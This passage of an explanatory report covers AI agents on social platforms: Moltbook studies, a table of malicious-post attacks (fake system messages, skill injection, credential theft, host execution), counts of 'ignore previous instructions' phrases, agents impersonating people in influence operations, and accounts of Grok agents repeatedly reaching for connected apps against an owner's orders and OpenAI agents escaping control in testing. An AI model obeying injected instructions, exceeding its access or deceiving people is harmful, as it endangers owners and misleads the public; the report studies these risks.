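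The weakness is that a regular check doesn't produce a regular post, since the agent can look at the feed and decide to write nothing. Moltbook also changed the interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data. An agent that nobody prompts can therefore get almost any score:

| What the unprompted agent does | Score | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hourly check | 0 | Autonomous |
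| Posts at a random one in ten checks | 0.95 | In between |
| Posts every four hours for a day, then every 30 minutes for a day | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours, with one 44-hour outage among 21 gaps | 1.4 | Human-influenced |

The last row matters because Li uses the shutdown to validate the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterward, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a long gap in its record, which raises its score, and Li describes no correction for this. Elsewhere, Li writes the opposite, that scheduled agents resumed before people re-engaged. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

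Li then searched for the first post on each of six famous themes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence because only four of the six original posters had a timing score. If Li had picked four classified agents at random, there would have been about a 51% chance that none was autonomous.

Most of the themes also became much less common after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that they had depended on people. But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions had suggested, also fell from 17.2% of posts to 4.4%, so a theme could evidently fade even if people hadn't prompted it.

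Li's method therefore doesn't prove that people wrote the famous posts. But claims that the agents acted spontaneously are weaker, because they need evidence that nobody prompted the agents, and the site couldn't provide it. Owners wrote their agents' personality files, Moltbook suggested "agent life" as a topic, and anyone could post as any agent. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist.

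### Do agents follow advice or only explicit steps?

Changes to Moltbook's instruction files provided a rough test of which instructions agents obey. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the files and compared agents' behaviour before and after six changes. They conclude that agents obey hard limits but ignore soft guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist.

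| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a new agent's first day | 32.9 actions that day | 4.0 |
| Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | 24,055 such posts a day | 4,167 |
| "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |
| New step to upvote anything the agent enjoys | 4.4% of comments upvoted | 4.8% |
| Replying on its own posts becomes the top priority | Authors active in 13.1% of threads | 12.7% |

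The last two rows directly test the claim about explicit steps and give it little support. Upvoting barely rose, and authors returned to their threads slightly less often after replying became their top priority. Both figures rest on only four days of data after the change.

The larger effects are also hard to interpret. Posting fell across the site after the cryptocurrency ban, so cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main community dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and it later rose above 50%. New agents were allowed three posts on their first day but averaged 3.57, so some must have exceeded the limit. The researchers had no comparison group that kept the old instructions, and thousands of agents were joining and leaving.

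An owner can still apply this by giving the agent a definite rule, such as "hold any reply that contains a person's name", instead of "be careful with people's names". If she can't enforce the rule in software and has to write it in the instructions, she should count how many replies containing names the agent holds before and after the change.

### Malicious posts and spam

Cheong, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, a report from 10a Labs, looked for posts that could harm an agent or its owner. They had a language model classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. Their main types of malicious post are:

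| Type | What the post offers or asks | What happens if the agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement manipulation | A fake system message orders it to upvote or follow | It promotes the attacker's posts |
| Skill injection | A useful new skill to download | It stores a stranger's instructions and may follow them later |
| Credential theft | A friendly question about secret keys | The attacker can use the owner's accounts |
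| Proxy installation | Free access to an expensive model | The attacker can read its prompts and alter the answers |
| Host execution | One command to join a project | A stranger's program runs on the owner's computer |

The model labelled 18.28% of posts harmful, but most of these were "manipulative", the category where human checkers disagreed most with its labels. The clearly malicious posts, which a security specialist also reviewed, made up 1.48%, or 3,378 posts. Many appeared in ordinary discussions of trading and automation, so an agent could come across them while looking for help. The study measured which posts agents could have read, but it did not measure how many agents obeyed them.

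Two accounts, probably under one operator, ran both spam campaigns that Cheong and colleagues identified on 31 January. The first campaign published 5,295 posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma" and the words "No more humans", including 4,999 in a single minute. A researcher who counted hostile posts without removing duplicates could easily have mistaken the campaign for a mass movement. The second published 1,884 cheerful greetings that hid fake system instructions to upvote and follow.

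Li found a still larger operation among the comments. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February, which made up almost a third of those collected in the first ten days. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This timing is much stronger evidence that the accounts shared an operator than irregular posting is that an account's operator is human.

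These accounts also distort the best-known finding about attacks. Zhang and colleagues searched posts and comments for patterns associated with attacks and flagged 15,915 cases. Of these, 31.9% were social engineering, which uses persuasion rather than a technical flaw, and 3.7% (about 590 cases) were prompt injection. Most of the rest were "API injection", apparently text with commands for a programming interface. These percentages don't measure how often attacks succeeded, and they depend heavily on the search terms. A separate scan in the same paper found 5,105 matches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

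Zhang and colleagues argue that social engineering worked best, since the site's four highest-scoring posts used it. The top post scored 730,718, but they counted only 27,269 agents on the site, so the votes can't have been one per agent. Another post in their data explained a flaw in the voting system and included code to send 50 votes at once. Three of the four highest-scoring posts came from accounts in Li's group of four.

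Flagged posts had six times the average score of other posts, but four of them supplied more than half of the flagged posts' total. The scores are therefore very weak evidence of what persuades an agent.

### What a single owner can't see

Each owner sees only their own agent's log, so they can easily miss a problem that is obvious across the whole site. Suppose one agent in 1,000 obeys a malicious post. If 39,500 agents read the post, about 40 obey it, but 999 owners in 1,000 find nothing wrong.

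Reading the text more carefully wouldn't necessarily reveal the spam. Li found that each of the four spam accounts posted more varied comments than an ordinary agent. Someone who read a few dozen comments from one account might have noticed nothing, because the 12-second pattern only appears when the accounts are compared. Zhang and colleagues similarly found an identical cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 agent names, an average of about 18 times per name.

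Researchers found at least one sign of coordination, such as similar names, matching hours of activity or copied text, in 13.7% of agents. Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Agents that run the same model and follow the same checklist may well be active at the same time and write the same sentence for different owners.

That shared checklist is a risk. If Moltbook published a harmful instruction in it by mistake, every agent that followed the checklist could receive the instruction within half an hour. Each owner would see one strange post and might rewrite her own agent's personality file, which wouldn't correct the checklist.

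An owner can see only some credential leaks. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like keys in messages from 101 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested several kinds of key in their own data and found none that worked, though some were days old and owners may have cancelled them. A filter on outgoing messages could catch such leaks, but it could not protect the 1.5 million keys in Moltbook's database, because no agent had posted them.

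Whoever runs the platform therefore has to do most of the supervision of many agents, because they can compare accounts. A limit on posts per minute would have stopped the flood of 4,999, although an operator can spread spam over more accounts. Detection also has to keep changing. After the four accounts went quiet, Li found new high-volume commenters with gaps of two or three seconds, which a search for 12-second gaps would have missed.

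An owner can still reduce her own exposure. She can have her agent follow a saved copy of the checklist, and read each new version herself before the agent switches to it. She can block the agent from installing anything it finds in a post. She should also occasionally compare the agent's log with its public account, since a post that appears on the account but not in the log came from somebody else.

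### What changes when people are the audience

The amount of conversation an agent generates is a poor test of how well it serves the public. A visitor might ask a museum's agent about wheelchair access, get the right answer and leave. By the measures used on Moltbook, that exchange would be a failure because the thread is shallow and its author never returns.

People also push back in ways that Moltbook's agents rarely did. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts and more than three million upvotes. On a public platform, people can complain about a wrong or offensive reply, or report it. Wikipedia's volunteers, for example, recognised TomWikiAssist and blocked it. An agent-only forum can't show how often people would catch such errors, or how many people would believe them.

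The attack rates on Moltbook don't apply to the museum's agent either. Anyone who posted there could expect agents to read the post, while most comments under a museum's post are meant for other people. The museum might receive far fewer malicious instructions per comment, but its agent might have access to a mailbox of donors' letters, so a single successful attack could do more damage.

Moltbook also doesn't show how agents behave when people aren't watching. People followed the site closely and shared its strangest posts, which gave owners a reason to prompt more of them. The records stop on 9 March 2026, when the site was six weeks old. The lessons from its security failures are easier to apply elsewhere, because those failures don't depend on who reads the posts. An agent that runs a command from a stranger's comment puts its owner's computer at risk on any platform.

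## How are posting agents used to impersonate, deceive and harass people?

The accounts that flooded Moltbook with spam presumably did what their operator wanted, so closer supervision by that operator would not have helped. Nor would it help when owners deliberately use agents to harm people or to hide that an agent is writing. An agent can pose as a specific real person or an invented one, reply as its owner without telling the reader, or run many accounts as if they belonged to different people.

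### What each deception does to its victims

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an agent that impersonated a real activist. People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had the agent imitate his writing and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. The operators also used archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The activist had no control over what the agent said in his name, and his contacts may have told strangers things that could put them in danger.

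An agent can deceive people without impersonating a real person, by posing as an unnamed human and inventing experiences. For example, its account might claim to belong to a widow who found comfort in volunteering at a museum. Another widow, moved by the invented story, may reply with her own without knowing that she is confiding in software.

Some owners want an agent to answer in their own voice. *The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025) describes Meta's AI Studio, which lets influencers build a bot that imitates their style when answering followers and labels its replies as AI. Without a label, only the owner has agreed to the arrangement. Usman, the buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building, thought Robb himself had written to him.

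An owner can also use many accounts to fake agreement. Suppose the museum's agent posts thirty reviews of the café from thirty invented visitors. Every review describes the cakes and prices accurately, but readers think thirty people liked the café enough to write about it.

| What the agent does | What the reader wrongly believes | Is it wrong if everything else is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Poses as a named person | This person wrote to me | Yes, because it uses the person's name without consent |
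| Poses as an unnamed human | Somebody lived through this or holds this view | Yes, because nobody did |
| Answers as its owner, with consent | The owner read my message and chose these words | Only if the reader relies on that |
| Runs many accounts as separate people | Many people agree independently | Yes, because the number is false |

A true statement can still deceive, because readers also treat its source as evidence. An agent that posts under an invented human identity hides the fact that no human is speaking. People also post under invented names, sometimes for good reasons such as fear of a government or an employer, but their readers are still right to think a human is speaking.

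It is harder to judge an agent that replies in its owner's name. Directors have long signed letters that their assistants wrote, and few people mind, but the director usually reads the letter first, whereas the owner of an unsupervised agent may not have read anything. The museum's agent does little harm by giving the opening hours in the director's name, but if it tells a bereaved family that the director was moved by their letter, it deceives them about what matters most to them. Labeling such messages as written by an agent solves most of this problem, whether or not the law requires it.

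None of these deceptions requires much autonomy. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera sort online personas by how much control people have over them and how open their operators are. Aitana López, a Spanish influencer whose images are AI-generated, reportedly earns up to €10,000 a month. Agency staff manage everything she posts, yet hundreds of thousands of followers engage with her as if she were real.

### The Zurich experiment

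People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. They wanted to measure whether the comments could change people's minds. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that they posted more than 1,700 comments on the forum, which has 3.8 million members.

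The agents also used invented identities. Those listed in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* include a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, based on the "deltas" that members award to comments that have changed their view. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera treat the experiment as proof that chatbots can pose as people and persuade them. The experiment clearly shows that chatbots can pose as people, but an unpublished draft is weak evidence for the size of the effect on people's views. A made-up account of an assault may have persuaded readers who would have dismissed the same argument from a stranger. Members of this forum also come to have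 their views challenged, so they may change their minds more readily than other people.

The researchers said they had reviewed the comments before posting "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". This close supervision may have removed insults or dangerous advice, but it could not remove the deception, because the researchers had designed the experiment around it. Because of the review, the results also reflect the reviewers' choices as well as the model's output, as with Truth Terminal's published posts.

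The forum banned AI-generated comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it afterwards. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance had made the study "crucial", according to an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The university stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and made formal legal demands. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it plainly unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

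The topic is important enough to study, but that doesn't justify using people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can get participants' consent to a study without telling them whether they are talking to an AI. The study loses some realism, because people who know they are in a study may behave differently, but people on an ordinary debate forum don't expect to be confiding in a research instrument.

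### Can an AI out-argue an expert?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that the researchers later extended, reports a study of 6,923 paid participants. They had agreed to take part, but the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader and rated it again. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the selected groups. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Many returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

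| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI limited to human length and speed | 9.7 | 0.0 |

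The last row suggests that the AI's lead depended on how fast and how much it wrote. Without limits, the AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead disappeared.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasion than the number of accurate claims, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. If an audience can't tell true claims from false ones, a dishonest owner has little reason to check them.

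In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

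Some of these conditions match a social platform, since participants typed messages to strangers without knowing whether a person was answering. The limited AI is closest to a comment thread, where replies are usually short. It only tied with the coached debaters, but that is still serious because few people ever argue with a world-class debater online, and an owner could run thousands of such agents.

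Participants were paid to stay in an uninterrupted one-on-one conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a reader on a feed can scroll past a comment in a second, and other people can contradict it. The unlimited AI's results therefore apply better to private messages, where someone has already chosen to keep talking. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may not reach the people it is supposed to persuade, and that the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

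### What real influence operations achieved

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. AI companies now regularly report on the operations they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, a total that also includes networks behind scams and cyberattacks.

Anthropic and OpenAI rate reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider distribution. The table shows six of Anthropic's nine cases, followed by two Chinese campaigns from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

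| Operation | What AI did | What people did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts | Chose the topics and talking points | Category Four |
| French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Set up the sites and a standard format | Category Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Helped build and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Sold access to the platform | Category Two |
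| Fake news in Bangladesh | Wrote stories in fixed batches | One person set it up, then did little | Category Three |
| Iranian exile group | Impersonated an activist and wrote posts | A committee approved content | Category Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | One person chose the messages | Category One |
| Chinese campaigns about data centres and tariffs | Wrote comments and made images | Chose the themes and hid their origin | Category One |

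In most of these cases, people had already decided what to say and used AI to write or program faster. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes another example, in which six X accounts posted comments from a single generated batch. The Bangladeshi operation came closest to running by itself, with scripts that scheduled videos months ahead.

Producing more text rarely brought more readers. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most drew little visible response. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. The Central African operation's radio station already had listeners, which probably mattered much more than the quality of its scripts.

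Fake accounts can also spread true information. Those in the data-centre campaign posed as ordinary Americans worried about electricity bills and linked to legitimate news stories. The worries may be well founded even though the campaign came from China, and OpenAI has an interest in the debate because it needs data centres.

These reports probably give a distorted picture of how well such operations work. Anthropic stopped several before they built an audience, so their low reach is partly due to the company's action. Each company sees only how its own models are used, and an operation that fooled everyone would not appear in any report. The Breakout Scale also measures how far content spread, not how many people believed it. The Bangladeshi videos reached Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience.

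### The argument about swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that much more capable operations are coming. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

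People had to write the posts for older networks of fake accounts, which tended to repeat the same text on a schedule and so were easier to detect. Agents could instead join many communities, write differently in each and learn which messages work. Readers would then see the same opinion from apparently unconnected people. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this false consensus could change what readers believe, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it.

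It would also undermine the "wisdom of crowds", which depends on independent judgments. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If one operator runs all 101 accounts, that operator decides the majority opinion. Swarms could also fill the web with text that later AI models learn from. Schroeder and colleagues cite a pro-Kremlin network that already seems to publish mainly for that purpose.

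Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possible rather than inevitable, and their main historical example gives a reason to doubt that the harms will occur. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that human-run operations are limited, and expect AI to overcome those limits. But if the operation failed because few people saw its posts, making posts easier to write would not have fixed that.

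Reach may limit posting agents' influence more than persuasiveness does. As a rough illustration, suppose a network of agents reaches 500 real people and shifts each person's views by 4 points on a 100-point scale, for a total of 2,000 points. A radio programme that shifts the views of 100,000 listeners by only 0.1 points each produces a total of 10,000. Doubling the agents' persuasiveness would raise their total only to 4,000.

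The operations in the table don't yet show that a swarm can build its own audience by winning followers, though Schroeder and colleagues could argue that one would, and it might. The Bangladeshi operation needed little oversight but worked in fixed batches, with no sign that it adapted to its audience. The Iranian exile group's agents shared long-term memory, but a committee still approved content. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's summary of a 2025 symposium in Oxford, describes the evidence of AI's actual effects on democratic life as "limited and mixed". The swarm argument is therefore a reasonable warning about what agents could do, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed public opinion on a large scale.

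### Harassment needs only one reader

Abuse can harm its target even if nobody else reads it. Fifty hostile messages from fifty accounts can feel like fifty angry people, even if one operator sent them all. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agents could adapt their abuse to the target's responses while seeming spontaneous. A journalist or politician may withdraw from public life before anyone proves that the campaign is artificial.

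People already use AI models to prepare harassment. In the data-centre case, the operators also asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". OpenAI says its models refused to generate inflammatory or personal attacks on him. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes an operation that used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. False reports can silence someone if a platform believes them and suspends the account.

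Other attempts could have put people in physical danger. The organiser in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the organiser turned to claims from anonymous sources instead.

There is much less evidence of agents running harassment campaigns with little human direction. Matias (2026), who also co-wrote the criticism of the Zurich experiment, asked publicly on 14 November 2026 whether anyone was collecting examples. He expected both directed and unintended harassment to become more common, but the only example he linked to was the attack on Scott Shambaugh, in which the role of the agent's owner remains uncertain.

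### Why supervision doesn't stop a malicious owner

Supervision helps when an agent does something its owner doesn't want. A malicious owner wants the agent to deceive people, so she won't reject a message for being deceptive. If she did the earlier calculation of whether approval is worthwhile, she wouldn't count a convincing lie as an error. She also wouldn't count the harm to the victim as a loss, because she either doesn't care about it or wants it.

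Approval can even make a deception more effective. Staff at the Iranian exile group corrected content before managers reviewed it, much as editors do in an honest newsroom. A careful reviewer can remove clumsy phrases or wrong local details that would make readers suspicious.

More autonomy mostly lets an owner do more with fewer people. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its work on cyberattacks. Autonomy increased the scale and speed of operations, but people directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. A rule that a person must approve every post would slow down the Bangladeshi operation if its owner obeyed it. It would not have changed the Zurich experiment, because people already reviewed the comments.

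### What refusals, account checks and detection can do

Someone other than the owner therefore has to set the limits. An AI developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused when a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Refusals work best when the harm is clear from a single request.

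Many requests don't reveal a deceptive purpose. The Kenyan operator used the same template to praise a minister and to advertise shops. Someone who asks for fifty cheerful posts may want harmless suggestions for one account or posts for fifty false accounts to publish, and the request may not show which. Persistent users also reword their requests. When Claude balked at parts of the Malaysian project, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building toward the same result.

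Developers can also ban accounts, but the person behind the Bangladeshi operation rotated through 29 of them. A ban doesn't necessarily remove what the owner has built elsewhere, because malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). If the owner runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on her own computer, the developer has no account to close.

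Social platforms can make false accounts more expensive by charging small subscription fees, one of several measures Schroeder and colleagues suggest. At $1 a month per account, the operator of 1,000 accounts would pay $1,000 a month, while an honest user would pay $1. That might deter a small marketing business, but probably not a government.

Platforms could also require proof that each account belongs to a human. Schroeder and colleagues caution that millions of people lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that dissidents may need anonymity. Malicious users can also gain control of verified accounts. Even an accurate check shows only that a person holds the account, and that person can let an agent write everything.

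Comparing accounts, as researchers did on Moltbook, can also expose a shared operator. Anthropic noticed the French agency's network after its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Agents that vary their wording and timing would be harder to find, and genuine campaigners could be mistaken for agents because they also post similar messages in bursts.

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many genuine accounts when false accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of them false. A detector that catches 90% of the false accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones would flag 900 false accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be false, so the platform should look for further evidence before it suspends anyone. Companies can find some of that evidence by sharing information. A tip from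 OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and outside investigators alerted it to the one in the Central African Republic.

These defences are weakest against an agent that poses as a named person in private messages. The platform may see only one account having ordinary conversations, with no group of accounts to compare it with. The activist's contacts could have phoned him to check, but the messages sounded like him, so they had no obvious reason to.

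## Who answers for an agent's posts, and what do platforms and laws require?

A person who knows that an agent has harmed them still has to work out whom to hold responsible. The candidates are the agent's owner, the maker of the agent software, the model's developer and the platform. Suppose the museum's agent replies to a comment overnight and falsely claims that a named art dealer sold stolen textiles, and one of the dealer's customers then cancels a $20,000 order.

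### What a court would ask about the post

The dealer would probably sue the museum first, because the post appeared on its account. In the United States, a private person who sues for defamation generally has to show that a false statement about them reached other people and harmed them, and that whoever published it was at least careless. A court would ask what the museum did to prevent such a post. Letting an agent accuse named people without review looks careless when a simple filter could have held the reply for a person to check. A record of careful testing would help the museum's defence.

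If the dealer is a public figure, he must show that the museum knew the claim was false or had serious doubts about it, not just that it was careless. But nobody at the museum had read the post, so nobody had doubts about it. An owner who never reads its agent's replies could then be harder to sue than one who skims every reply. A court might avoid that result by treating the decision to publish unread accusations as reckless in itself, but this is unsettled. English law puts less weight on fault. The dealer would have to show serious harm to his reputation, and the museum would then need a defence, such as proof that the claim was true.

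An agent's owner is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who relied on bad advice rather than a stranger whose reputation was harmed.

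The dealer could also sue the maker of the agent software. A court would ask whether the design was unreasonably unsafe, for example because the software published replies that the museum had set it to hold. US courts haven't settled when product liability covers software, and that area of law mostly deals with injuries and damaged property. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software but doesn't cover harm to reputation.

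A contract may not protect the maker either. Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does, according to The Straits Times. Those terms can help Meta in a dispute with the user, but the dealer never agreed to them.

A claim against the model's developer would be harder to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he faced an embezzlement claim. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes, and the host had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss. The dealer's customer did believe the post, which carried no warning, but the dealer would still have to show that the developer was at fault for a sentence that the museum's agent wrote under the museum's instructions.

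In the United States, the platform has the best protection, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating it as the publisher of somebody else's words. That protection is much weaker when the platform's own agent writes the post, as Grok does on X. Section 230 also protects users who pass on other people's words, so the museum might argue that its agent's words came from the model's developer. That argument is weaker because the museum wrote the instructions and started the agent, but courts haven't decided how far Section 230 covers generated text. In the EU, a platform that hosts a post can lose its protection if it learns that the post is illegal and doesn't act quickly.

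### Responsibility and control

Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier on who should answer for an agent. If a dog bites someone, he argues, the owner can't say "not my fault, the dog went rogue." Schneier applies this to the companies that release agents, but the museum also resembles the dog's owner because it chose the agent, gave it an account and let it act on its own.

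The comparison fails on control, because a company can change its agent overnight, while a breeder can't change a dog's behaviour after selling it. The owner may also have no way to restrain the agent. NewCore, an agent security company, reported that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to reach apps connected to NewCore employees' accounts, such as email and Slack. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts succeeded, but NewCore reported that it had no switch to disable this behaviour until xAI added one.

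Making that owner answer alone would be unfair, because responsibility should depend on what each party could have prevented. The museum chose to let replies go out unread, so it should answer for that choice. If it had switched on an approval step that then failed, the software maker should answer for at least part of the harm. Courts in many places can already divide losses between several defendants, though few have had to do so in a case involving an agent.

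### California's complaint against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, even though it knew they were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

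California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI told the state about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

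The state wants court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 occasions counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. A court could count violations differently, but the ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports and safeguards OpenAI has produced since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

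Even if California wins, the judgment may not help the dealer much. OpenAI both developed and owned the agents in those tests, so the court wouldn't have to decide how to divide responsibility between a developer and a customer. The case also concerns hacking and safety claims, not false posts.

### When an agent acts through a user's account

Amazon's case against Perplexity is closer to an ordinary owner's position. When a user asks the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court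 suspended the order and then threw it out on 4 August.

The appeals court's reasoning in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, written by Judge Smith (2026), depends on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The federal law applies to "whoever" gains access without authorization, which means a person or an organisation. Perplexity's AI assistant is neither, so the court treated it as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, because the pages went to the user's browser first. The court therefore found that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime.

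The ruling concerned a temporary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these facts. The court noted that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other kinds of case, including tort claims. Defamation is a tort, so the ruling doesn't establish whether the museum must pay the dealer or whether the museum's suppliers could be liable.

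An older decision better fits an agent that sends messages. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable under the anti-hacking law. Power let people combine their social media contacts on one page, and its promotion caused messages to go to users' friends on Facebook. Power continued after Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop. Users had agreed to take part, but their consent wasn't enough to protect Power from liability. Smith distinguishes the case partly because the court in 2016 had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook.

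Who risks liability may therefore depend on whose computer contacts the website. Comet runs on the user's computer, while Meta runs each Muse agent on a virtual machine in the cloud. If Muse contacts a website directly from Meta's computers, Meta may find it harder to argue that only the user accessed it. The Ninth Circuit has not decided that question.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint 11 days later. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that on 1 December a judge removed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

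### What platforms allow

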